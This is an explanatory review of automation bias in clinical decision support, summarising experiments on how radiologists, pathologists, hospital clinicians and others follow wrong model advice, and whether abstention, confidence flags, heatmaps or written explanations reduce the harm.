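# Overreliance on wrong model predictions in clinical decision support, and abstention and confidence flags as safeguards

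## Clinical decision support and what it means to rely on it too much

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. A simple example is a prescribing system that alerts the clinician when a newly ordered drug interacts with one the patient already takes. In the United States, some of this software counts as a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency decides which. A summary by the training provider CITI Program lists examples that usually fall outside the device rules, including drug-interaction and allergy alerts, sets of standard orders that follow a guideline, and ranked lists of possible diagnoses or treatments.

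Newer tools use models that learn from the records or images of past patients, and they present their output in different ways. Some show scores. In an experiment in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a hospital clinician with a breathless patient sees separate scores from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each on a coloured bar that runs from "unlikely" to "likely". In breast screening, detection software marks areas of a mammogram that the radiologist could otherwise overlook. Electrocardiograph software suggests a diagnosis, such as atrial fibrillation, and a chatbot answers typed questions in prose.

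Some tools add a confidence flag, which is a number, colour or label that shows the model's confidence about one case. The flag is distinct from the prediction, but one number often conveys both. For example, if scores above 50 count as pneumonia, a score of 95 reads as a confident yes and a score of 52 as a marginal one. Other tools abstain, which means they give no prediction on a case or on one question about it. Designers offer both features as safeguards against clinicians following wrong predictions.

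In all these settings the clinician still makes the decision, at least formally. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the clinician's role changes from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. It adds that people do not always review well.

### Automation bias and its two errors

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for errors that people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of carefully searching for and checking information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a related laboratory experiment with students. Those who had a monitoring aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while those without an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed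 an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges contradicting them were always accurate.

Those two results correspond to the two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, either without checking it against other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no advice.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that they should not have been given. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the system gave alerts but not for the dangerous drug, students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, far more often than with no alerts at all. Every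 one of these scenarios also contained a false alert about a safe drug, and students left that drug out 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The students had a drug reference and had been told to check it. The false alerts may have distracted them from some of the dangerous drugs, but both kinds of error clearly rose when the system was wrong.

The term "commission error" can be misleading because the error can consist of not acting. In the prescribing experiment, it was withholding a drug. Commission and omission errors also do not correspond to false positives (diagnosing or treating a condition that is absent) and false negatives (missing or not treating one that is present). For example, a radiologist who dismisses a tumour because a model rated the image as normal makes a commission error by following wrong advice, and the result is a false negative.

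The absence of an alert needs particular care, because people learn to treat it as information. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) reviewed work on alerting tools and drew on their own study of mammogram readers. They use Joachim Meyer's distinction between complying with a warning and relying on the absence of one. If a tool catches most cancers and also marks many harmless spots, a reader is right to infer that an unmarked film is probably clear, and may search it less thoroughly. This makes the reader more likely to miss a cancer that the tool has also missed.

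The same review cautions against the term "over-reliance", and more strongly against "complacency", because both attribute the error to the operator's attitude. Alberdi and colleagues found that detection software helped some readers on some cases and hurt some readers on others, and that the harm could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool. Readers can miss cancers for reasons other than blind trust, even if the errors look the same from outside. Sorting through false marks takes time and attention. A screening programme can also recall only so many women, so a reader who recalls more of the marked films may become stricter about the unmarked ones. It therefore seems best to use "automation bias" to describe what people do with advice, and to leave the reason open until an experiment isolates it.

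Two related terms recur in the clinical literature. AHRQ uses "automation complacency" to mean poor monitoring of a system that is usually reliable, and "confirmation bias" to mean scrutinising evidence less when it fits what one already believes. Confirmation bias can produce the same behaviour as automation bias when a model agrees with the clinician's hunch. Overreliance can affect treatment outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that the patient did not need.

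### Four outcomes of advice

To count how often automation bias does harm, one has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have the person decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The method keeps only the four in which the first decision and the advice disagree. When they agree, as when a doctor suspects pneumonia, sees "pneumonia" on the screen and treats for pneumonia, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the model or on the X-ray.

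| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Underreliance |

Overreliance is following a model's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. Underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Looser definitions are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which would also include a clinician who was going to make the same mistake anyway. The stricter definition counts only cases where the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one.

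The table of four outcomes also applies well to diagnosis. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used it with 46 lay people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with a model's help. Because there are three possible diagnoses, the person and the model can give different wrong answers, and the table doesn't cover those cases. Jabbour and colleagues' task avoids this problem because each condition is a separate yes-or-no question.

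Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from the table. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first judgement when it was right and the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the right answer when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. A perfect user scores 100% on both. In their experiment, people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with a model that was wrong on half the reviews shown. Those who saw plain advice scored about 72% for self-reliance and 30% for AI reliance. Their accuracy was 55.5% alone and 53.9% with advice, a small change that does not show that they rejected good advice in about 70% of the cases where they needed it.

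A fall in average accuracy is a poor guide to whether clinicians rely on a model too much or too little. Leaving aside cases where clinician and model initially agree, accuracy with advice equals accuracy alone, plus the errors that the advice corrected, minus the right answers that it spoiled. Underreliance cannot by itself push clinicians below their unaided accuracy, but it removes corrections that would have made up for the spoiled answers. Suppose that clinicians in two hospitals each get 70 of 100 cases right alone, and that each group meets 20 cases where only the clinician is right and 20 where only the model is. In the first hospital, they follow the bad advice 6 times and the good advice twice, while in the second they follow the bad advice 16 times and the good advice 12 times. Both groups end up with 66 correct answers, but they would need nearly opposite remedies because clinicians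 in the first hospital mostly ignore the model and those in the second mostly follow it.

An overall improvement in performance can also hide overreliance on wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with a model's help. Their performance improved overall, but wrong advice still overturned correct first judgements at a rate of 7%.

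Much clinical software shows its advice together with the case, so there is no initial judgement to compare with the final decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work through what can go wrong in that setting. Suppose a model is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it on seven. If the three recommendations the person rejects are the three wrong ones, the person gets all ten decisions right. If the three rejected recommendations are right, the person gets only four decisions right, with the same amount of reliance. A person who could not tell good advice from bad, and followed 70% of it at random, would expect to score 58%, worse than the model's 70% on its own.

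When a study has no record of what clinicians thought before seeing the model's advice, researchers can still test for overreliance by comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without the advice on cases where the model is wrong. The comparison can be between different clinicians or between the same clinicians on different cases. Lower accuracy with the advice suggests overreliance in the group, but doesn't show which individual decisions were affected. Results from these cases are also a poor guide to average performance in a clinic where the model is usually right.

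None of this measures trust. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude towards the system as a whole, from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor short of time may follow a tool without trusting it. The hope is that confidence flags will improve trust calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a model and how reliable it is, and that this will make reliance more appropriate.

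### Three workflows

Research on abstention uses the word "deferral" for arrangements that put the clinician in quite different positions.

In the most familiar one the model advises on every case. The clinician sees a prediction each time, good or bad, and decides.

Under selective prediction, the model gives advice only where its designers judge it reliable enough, and abstains elsewhere. The clinician still decides every case. The model can abstain on a whole case or part of one. For example, Jabbour and colleagues' tool might show its scores for pneumonia and lung disease but, for heart failure, show only a message that the model "defers to you". A model can also abstain without any message, leaving the clinician to guess what the empty space means.

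With partial automation, the model decides some cases alone and defers the rest, meaning that it abstains and passes the decision to a person. No clinician reviews the cases the model decides alone, so no clinician can catch a confident mistake in them. Overreliance as defined in the table cannot happen in these cases, because nobody receives advice. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on how well the model selects the cases it decides alone.

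Selective prediction and partial automation are easy to confuse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) describe three broad modes of joint work, in which the model serves as an assistant or second reader, triages or allocates tasks, or produces outputs that a clinician verifies and signs off. They place deferral to experts under task allocation, a category that could include both models that abstain and models that act. Liu and Liu (2026) draw a clearer distinction in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. Their scale has five levels, from supplying information to managing care autonomously, and its most useful distinction is between software that prepares an action for a clinician to approve and software that may act without approval of the individual case. Neither advice on every case nor selective prediction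 lets the software act without that approval, but partial automation does, at least where the model's decision takes effect without a clinician's sign-off.

### What abstention promises

A model that is usually reliable can make a fully confident prediction about a patient unlike any in its training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how such a system may fail to "fail safely" when it keeps predicting a low risk of cancer and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Selective prediction, in which the model abstains on some cases, is meant to prevent this. If the abstention rule withholds the bad predictions, the clinician cannot follow them but still sees the good ones. Identifying the bad predictions is a separate technical problem.

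The promise also depends on what the clinician does next. Jabbour and colleagues point out that most evaluations are simulations. Researchers collect clinicians' unaided decisions and the model's predictions on the same past cases. They then calculate how the two would have done together, using the clinician's unaided decision wherever the model abstains. If the model abstains on 20 cases and clinicians got 12 of them right unaided, the team is counted as getting 12 right.

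That step assumes that clinicians who learn that the model has abstained decide exactly as they would without a model. This may not hold, because a clinician might take the abstention to mean that the case is hard, or that the model detected no heart failure. Mammogram readers who learn that an unmarked film is probably clear make the second kind of inference. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent it by having participants confirm, before they could continue, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it abstains. Whether such a warning is enough has to be tested with clinicians who see it, because a simulation built from unaided decisions cannot show its effect.

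## Radiologists shown wrong mammogram categories

Withholding a wrong prediction protects a patient only if the clinician would otherwise have followed it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions supposedly from an AI system. No such system existed, and the researchers supplied the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

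The suggestions and ratings used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a scale from the American College of Radiology. Category 1 means the mammogram shows nothing abnormal, and category 2 means it shows something benign. Category 3 is for probably benign findings that need a follow-up scan within months. Category 4 is for suspicious findings, which usually lead to a biopsy, and category 5 is for findings that are very likely to be cancer. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images before deciding. Researchers can group the categories to get a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, for example, treated 1 to 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant.

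Dratsch and colleagues counted how often radiologists chose the correct category. The table combines their results with each group's size and experience from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
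| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Applying the table's rates to the 40 test mammograms gives overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones.

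The percentages do not show how serious the errors were. A radiologist who chooses category 4 instead of 5 makes an error on this measure, but the patient would probably have a biopsy either way. Choosing category 2 instead of 4 could leave a cancer untreated.

### How much of the gap is overreliance

The table compares ratings of mammograms that came with right suggestions and ratings of other mammograms that came with wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also notes, so the difference between 80% and 20% doesn't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. The right suggestions probably raised the higher figure. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly alone, for example, then right suggestions added about 25 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 35, and only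 the 35 points would be overreliance. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) raises other concerns about the design. The AI was simulated, the opening run of correct suggestions established its credibility, the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient could be harmed. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

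Some of these features do not exaggerate the effect. Radiologists also come to trust a clinic's software because it is right most of the time, so the opening run of correct suggestions is fairly realistic. The high error rate could even have made the radiologists more careful if they noticed some of the mistakes, whereas someone who sees a wrong suggestion once a month may be less prepared for it. On the other hand, a radiologist with a real patient may check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), average reading times fell as the experiment went on, which could reflect growing trust or simply practice.

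A smaller study at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did include an unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with a model's advice. The team changed 30% of the model's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 such cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own initial reading, they changed a correct judgement to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Forming an opinion first therefore seems to have given little protection, although six readers are too few to be sure. Both rates roughly halved in a later round that added heatmaps meant to explain the advice.

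### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Researchers studied similar problems long before current AI models, using older computer-aided detection software that left some cancers unmarked. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with the software's output, and another 19 judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers chose cases so that the output was wrong for half of those cancers. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest where the software had failed to mark the cancer correctly.

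The same group reanalysed a larger trial in which the software had made no difference on average, and found a mix of help and harm, AuntMinnieEurope reported. *The message matters* summarises later experiments that also found people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had no software.

Commercial AI software can have the same effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) on those 14 fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Because the study compared readers with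 their own unaided readings, it is stronger evidence of harm than the gap in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

In contrast, readers did better with the software on 14 cases without cancer that it had marked. Their median specificity, the share of such cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that the software marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so a low score could reassure the reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did with the software.

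Both changes may have another explanation. All the readers worked alone first, and they may have become less willing to recall women by the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the software had no influence. The eye-tracking results give some reason to doubt this. Taib says in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that the readers' visual search changed only when the software was wrong. But the changes were small. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it.

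### Wrong advice from a person

People may follow wrong advice whether or not it comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

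Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still followed it. Clinicians' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether they overrely on it.

Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, and about 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other doctors, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. The researchers call doctors who misdiagnosed both "susceptible", but two X-rays are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each X-ray, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right, which is close to the 28% observed for each.

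Based on the individual results, radiologists were wrong on an estimated average of 50% of the X-rays with wrong advice, and the other doctors on an estimated 62%. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nobody worked without advice, so some of these errors would have happened anyway. Two of the X-rays on which wrong advice made a particularly large difference had abnormalities in places doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

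### Why the pathology figure is so much lower

The 7% rate in Aubreville's pathology experiment is lower than these results, but it measures something different. The 28 experts judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again two weeks later with the model's estimates. In this analysis, an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value. One type of DNA test requires at least 25%, and a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative.

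The experts made 560 estimates with the model's help. In 38 of these (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of 25% moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the model. But the 560 include all the estimates for which the model was right, where this kind of error was impossible. Suppose the model was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images. The experts would then have received wrong advice 140 times and made this error in 27% of those cases. If their first judgement had been right in 110 of the 140, they would have abandoned a right answer 35% of the time.

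The mammogram results can also be converted to a share of all ratings. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' test mammograms. If overreliance explained the whole gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions, wrong advice would have caused errors in about 18% of all ratings by inexperienced radiologists and 11% of those by very experienced ones. The 7% pathology rate is still lower, but it is much closer to these figures than to the 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced radiologists.

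Different standards of correctness probably explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. A radiologist who moved by one BI-RADS category made an error, while a pathologist could change an estimate from 60% to 40% and still be right. The pathology count also leaves out experts who were wrong at first and remained wrong, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' figures include every incorrect rating. A rate based on all decisions measures how often a particular tool spoils a clinician's judgement. Counting only the cases where the advice was wrong better measures how strongly wrong advice influences people.

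Even the 38 errors may not all be due to the model. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, and some experts' estimates would probably have crossed the 25% threshold on a second attempt without any help. No group repeated the task without the model, so the experiment cannot separate that variation from the model's influence. With the model's help, experts also corrected 29 first judgements that were on the wrong side of the threshold, fewer than the 38 that moved to the wrong side. The experts' estimates improved overall, but this did not guarantee better decisions at the threshold that matters for the test.

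### Experience and time pressure

Experience helped in most of these studies, but how much seems to depend on the kind of error. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases when it came first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, though each group had only two people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference among nine readers looking for brain aneurysms. When the software gave false alarms, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

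That fits with the British screening readers, who also resisted false alarms but missed many more of the cancers that the software had not marked. This is probably because an expert can check a mark by looking closely at one place, but must search all of an unmarked image. Experience may be less useful when the software fails to mark a cancer.

The pathology experiment also tested time pressure by giving the experts a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates each. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference could easily be chance, because the errors varied widely and there were only 19 in each condition.

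Aubreville's team had stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the model when short of time. The researchers scored reliance by how far each expert moved from their first estimate toward the model's, from 0 if the expert kept the first estimate to 1 if the expert adopted the model's. An expert who first said 20%, saw the model's estimate of 40% and then said 30% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts had lower scores.

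The score does not capture the direction of a change, which is an important weakness. In the same example, an expert who moved away from the model's advice, from 20% to 10%, would still score 0.25. The score also combines responses to good and bad advice, so the lower scores of experienced pathologists could partly reflect underreliance. A countdown on each image only roughly imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting.

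## Hospital clinicians shown a biased model with explanations

Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment and Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment included no readings without advice, so neither could separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues measured both in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), which preceded their work on selective prediction. They also tested a possible remedy, showing clinicians what the model had based each prediction on so that they could recognise bad ones.

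The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read nine short vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause, and a patient could have more than one.

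Everyone first worked through two vignettes without a model, which gave a baseline. Six more vignettes came with a model's scores, three from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. These comparisons exclude the ninth vignette. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the scores and 231 to see only the scores.

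One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. This imitates a common fault in which a model learns a shortcut, a pattern that holds in its training data but has little to do with the disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives another example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female lowers the risk. Such a model can look accurate on average because its errors are concentrated in one group of patients.

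Without a model, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Scores only | Scores with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The figures could understate how strongly clinicians followed a biased score, because they average over three diagnoses. If the bias affected only the pneumonia score, and clinicians judged the other two conditions as well as before, an overall fall of 11.3 points would mean a fall of about 34 points for pneumonia.

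The baseline was measured on only two vignettes per clinician, which always came first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of any change from the baseline. The 14.2-point gap between the standard and the biased model is more reliable, because the same clinicians saw both models and the baseline cancels out.

### What the heatmaps revealed

The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays on the chest X-ray that marked the areas with the most influence on the model's score. They revealed the fault. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, not of pneumonia. In one example from the University of Michigan, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia even though the patient did not have it and the heatmap clearly marked features outside the lungs.

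To reject a prediction using a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the marked area is irrelevant, conclude that the model used a shortcut, and disregard a score that may be the most prominent number on the screen. The heatmap helps only with the first step. It shows where the model found its evidence but does not identify age as a factor, and a clinician could easily mistake a patch of colour over the ribs for a slightly misplaced patch over the lung. Jabbour similarly told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

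A heatmap also cannot expose an error when the model bases its prediction on the right part of the lung but interprets it incorrectly. The heatmap marks the correct area, so the clinician has no reason to suspect a mistake. The age bias should have been comparatively easy to detect.

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss, and the result does not establish that they had no effect. They were not enough to undo the loss, because even at the favourable end of the table's interval comparing clinicians with heatmaps to those with no model, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with the heatmaps.

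### How much bias cancels the benefit

A hospital that installs a model does not know in advance how many of its predictions will carry a bias. Jabbour and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation of how many it could tolerate. Let *p* be the share of cases with a biased prediction. Without explanations, the average change in accuracy is

(1 − *p*) × 2.9 − *p* × 11.3

The average gain is zero when *p* = 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 2.9 / 14.2, or about 20%. If 10% of cases have a biased prediction, clinicians gain about 1.5 points on average. At 30% they lose about 1.4 points, and at 50%, the share in the experiment, they lose 4.2. With explanations, the average gain is zero when *p* = 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 4.4 / 13.5, or about 33%.

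The rise in the break-even point from 20% without explanations to 33% with them is weak evidence that heatmaps let a hospital tolerate more bias. It comes from two small differences, 1.5 points with the standard model and about 2 with the biased one, and the second could be due to chance. The break-even points are also very uncertain. Combining the least favourable ends of the intervals in the table, and then the most favourable ends, gives a range from 3% to 42% without explanations and from 13% to 58% with them. Combining the extremes this way exaggerates the uncertainty, but the two ranges overlap heavily.

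The break-even point also depends heavily on the baseline. If practice raised everyone's accuracy by one point after the first two vignettes, the true gain from the standard model was 1.9 points and the true loss from the biased model was 12.3 points. The break-even point without explanations would fall from 20% to 13%.

The calculation also assumes that clinicians respond to a biased prediction the same way regardless of how often they see one. In the experiment, three of the six predictions were biased. If clinicians are less prepared for errors they rarely see, the break-even point would be lower in practice. Clinicians may also have failed to notice three biased predictions in quick succession, but might spot the pattern with elderly patients after using the model for a year.

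The calculation also treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, although missing a pneumonia and treating one that isn't there have different consequences. The standard model made ordinary mistakes too, and the gain of 2.9 points already includes their effect, so *p* is not the model's error rate. A hospital therefore can't conclude that a model that is right 80% of the time is at the break-even point.

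An average gain can also hide a loss for some patients. At *p* = 10%, clinicians are 1.5 points more accurate overall but 11.3 points less accurate for the patients about whom the model is biased. A geriatric ward could be well past the break-even point even if the hospital as a whole is well below it. Withholding the model's predictions for those patients would keep the gain and remove the loss, provided that clinicians then did as well as they had at baseline. The same group later tested whether they did in its study of selective prediction.

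### Heatmaps for neurosurgeons and radiographers

Other experiments with heatmaps have also found little benefit beyond that of the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a visual explanation, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7% of those collected) that the reviewers rated as having a low risk of bias.

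Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed participants the heatmap before the prediction, so that the effect of each could be measured separately. The 94 participants were student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Each looked at three examinations of an arm or hand from a set of 21 and decided whether anything was wrong. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the model's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

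| Model's diagnosis | No help | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the model was right, the heatmap did not improve accuracy, but the diagnosis improved it a lot. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell slightly at each step, though not significantly. Participants working alone did better on the examinations the model got wrong than on those it got right. Because the model's errors were not concentrated in the cases people found hard, it would have made sense to leave those examinations to people.

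The heatmap seems to have reduced accuracy most on examinations with a fracture or other abnormality. Accuracy on these fell significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%, after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. A heatmap concentrated on the wrong area may have drawn attention away from the abnormality.

Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers. They reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for radiographers, and when the model was wrong their accuracy fell by 9.6 points over the two steps, compared with 4.3. These figures are rough because accuracy was low throughout and participants used their own devices. For 43% of them this was a mobile phone, on which a hairline fracture would be hard to see.

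### Explanations in words

Viewers have to work out for themselves what a heatmap means, but a language model can write an explanation that spells out the meaning for them. This makes the written explanation persuasive whether or not the prediction is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of explanation in a large experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

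In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every image with and without the help of a model, which was right on ten and wrong on two. Some people saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text.

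The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the share of wrong predictions at which the average gain would disappear, based on the break-even calculation and Xu and colleagues' figures.

| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 37% |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 38% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 39% |
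| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 39% |

Written explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the model was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The two grew almost in proportion, so the break-even point hardly moved. People followed the model more in both cases. If the explanations had helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones, the gain would have grown while the loss shrank. Because the model was right on ten of the 12 images, written explanations still raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, and would have seemed a success to anyone who looked only at the averages.

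GPT-4V wrote each explanation to support another model's prediction. In one case, the model had classed an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign. The texts rarely invented features, but more often described ambiguous ones as if they met the criteria for the diagnosis. People were also more willing to trust a written explanation than a heatmap when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they found vague or generic text more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might do less harm.

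In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task: typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, in a set that covered 34 conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the model, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Written explanations helped them the least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise made them resilient.

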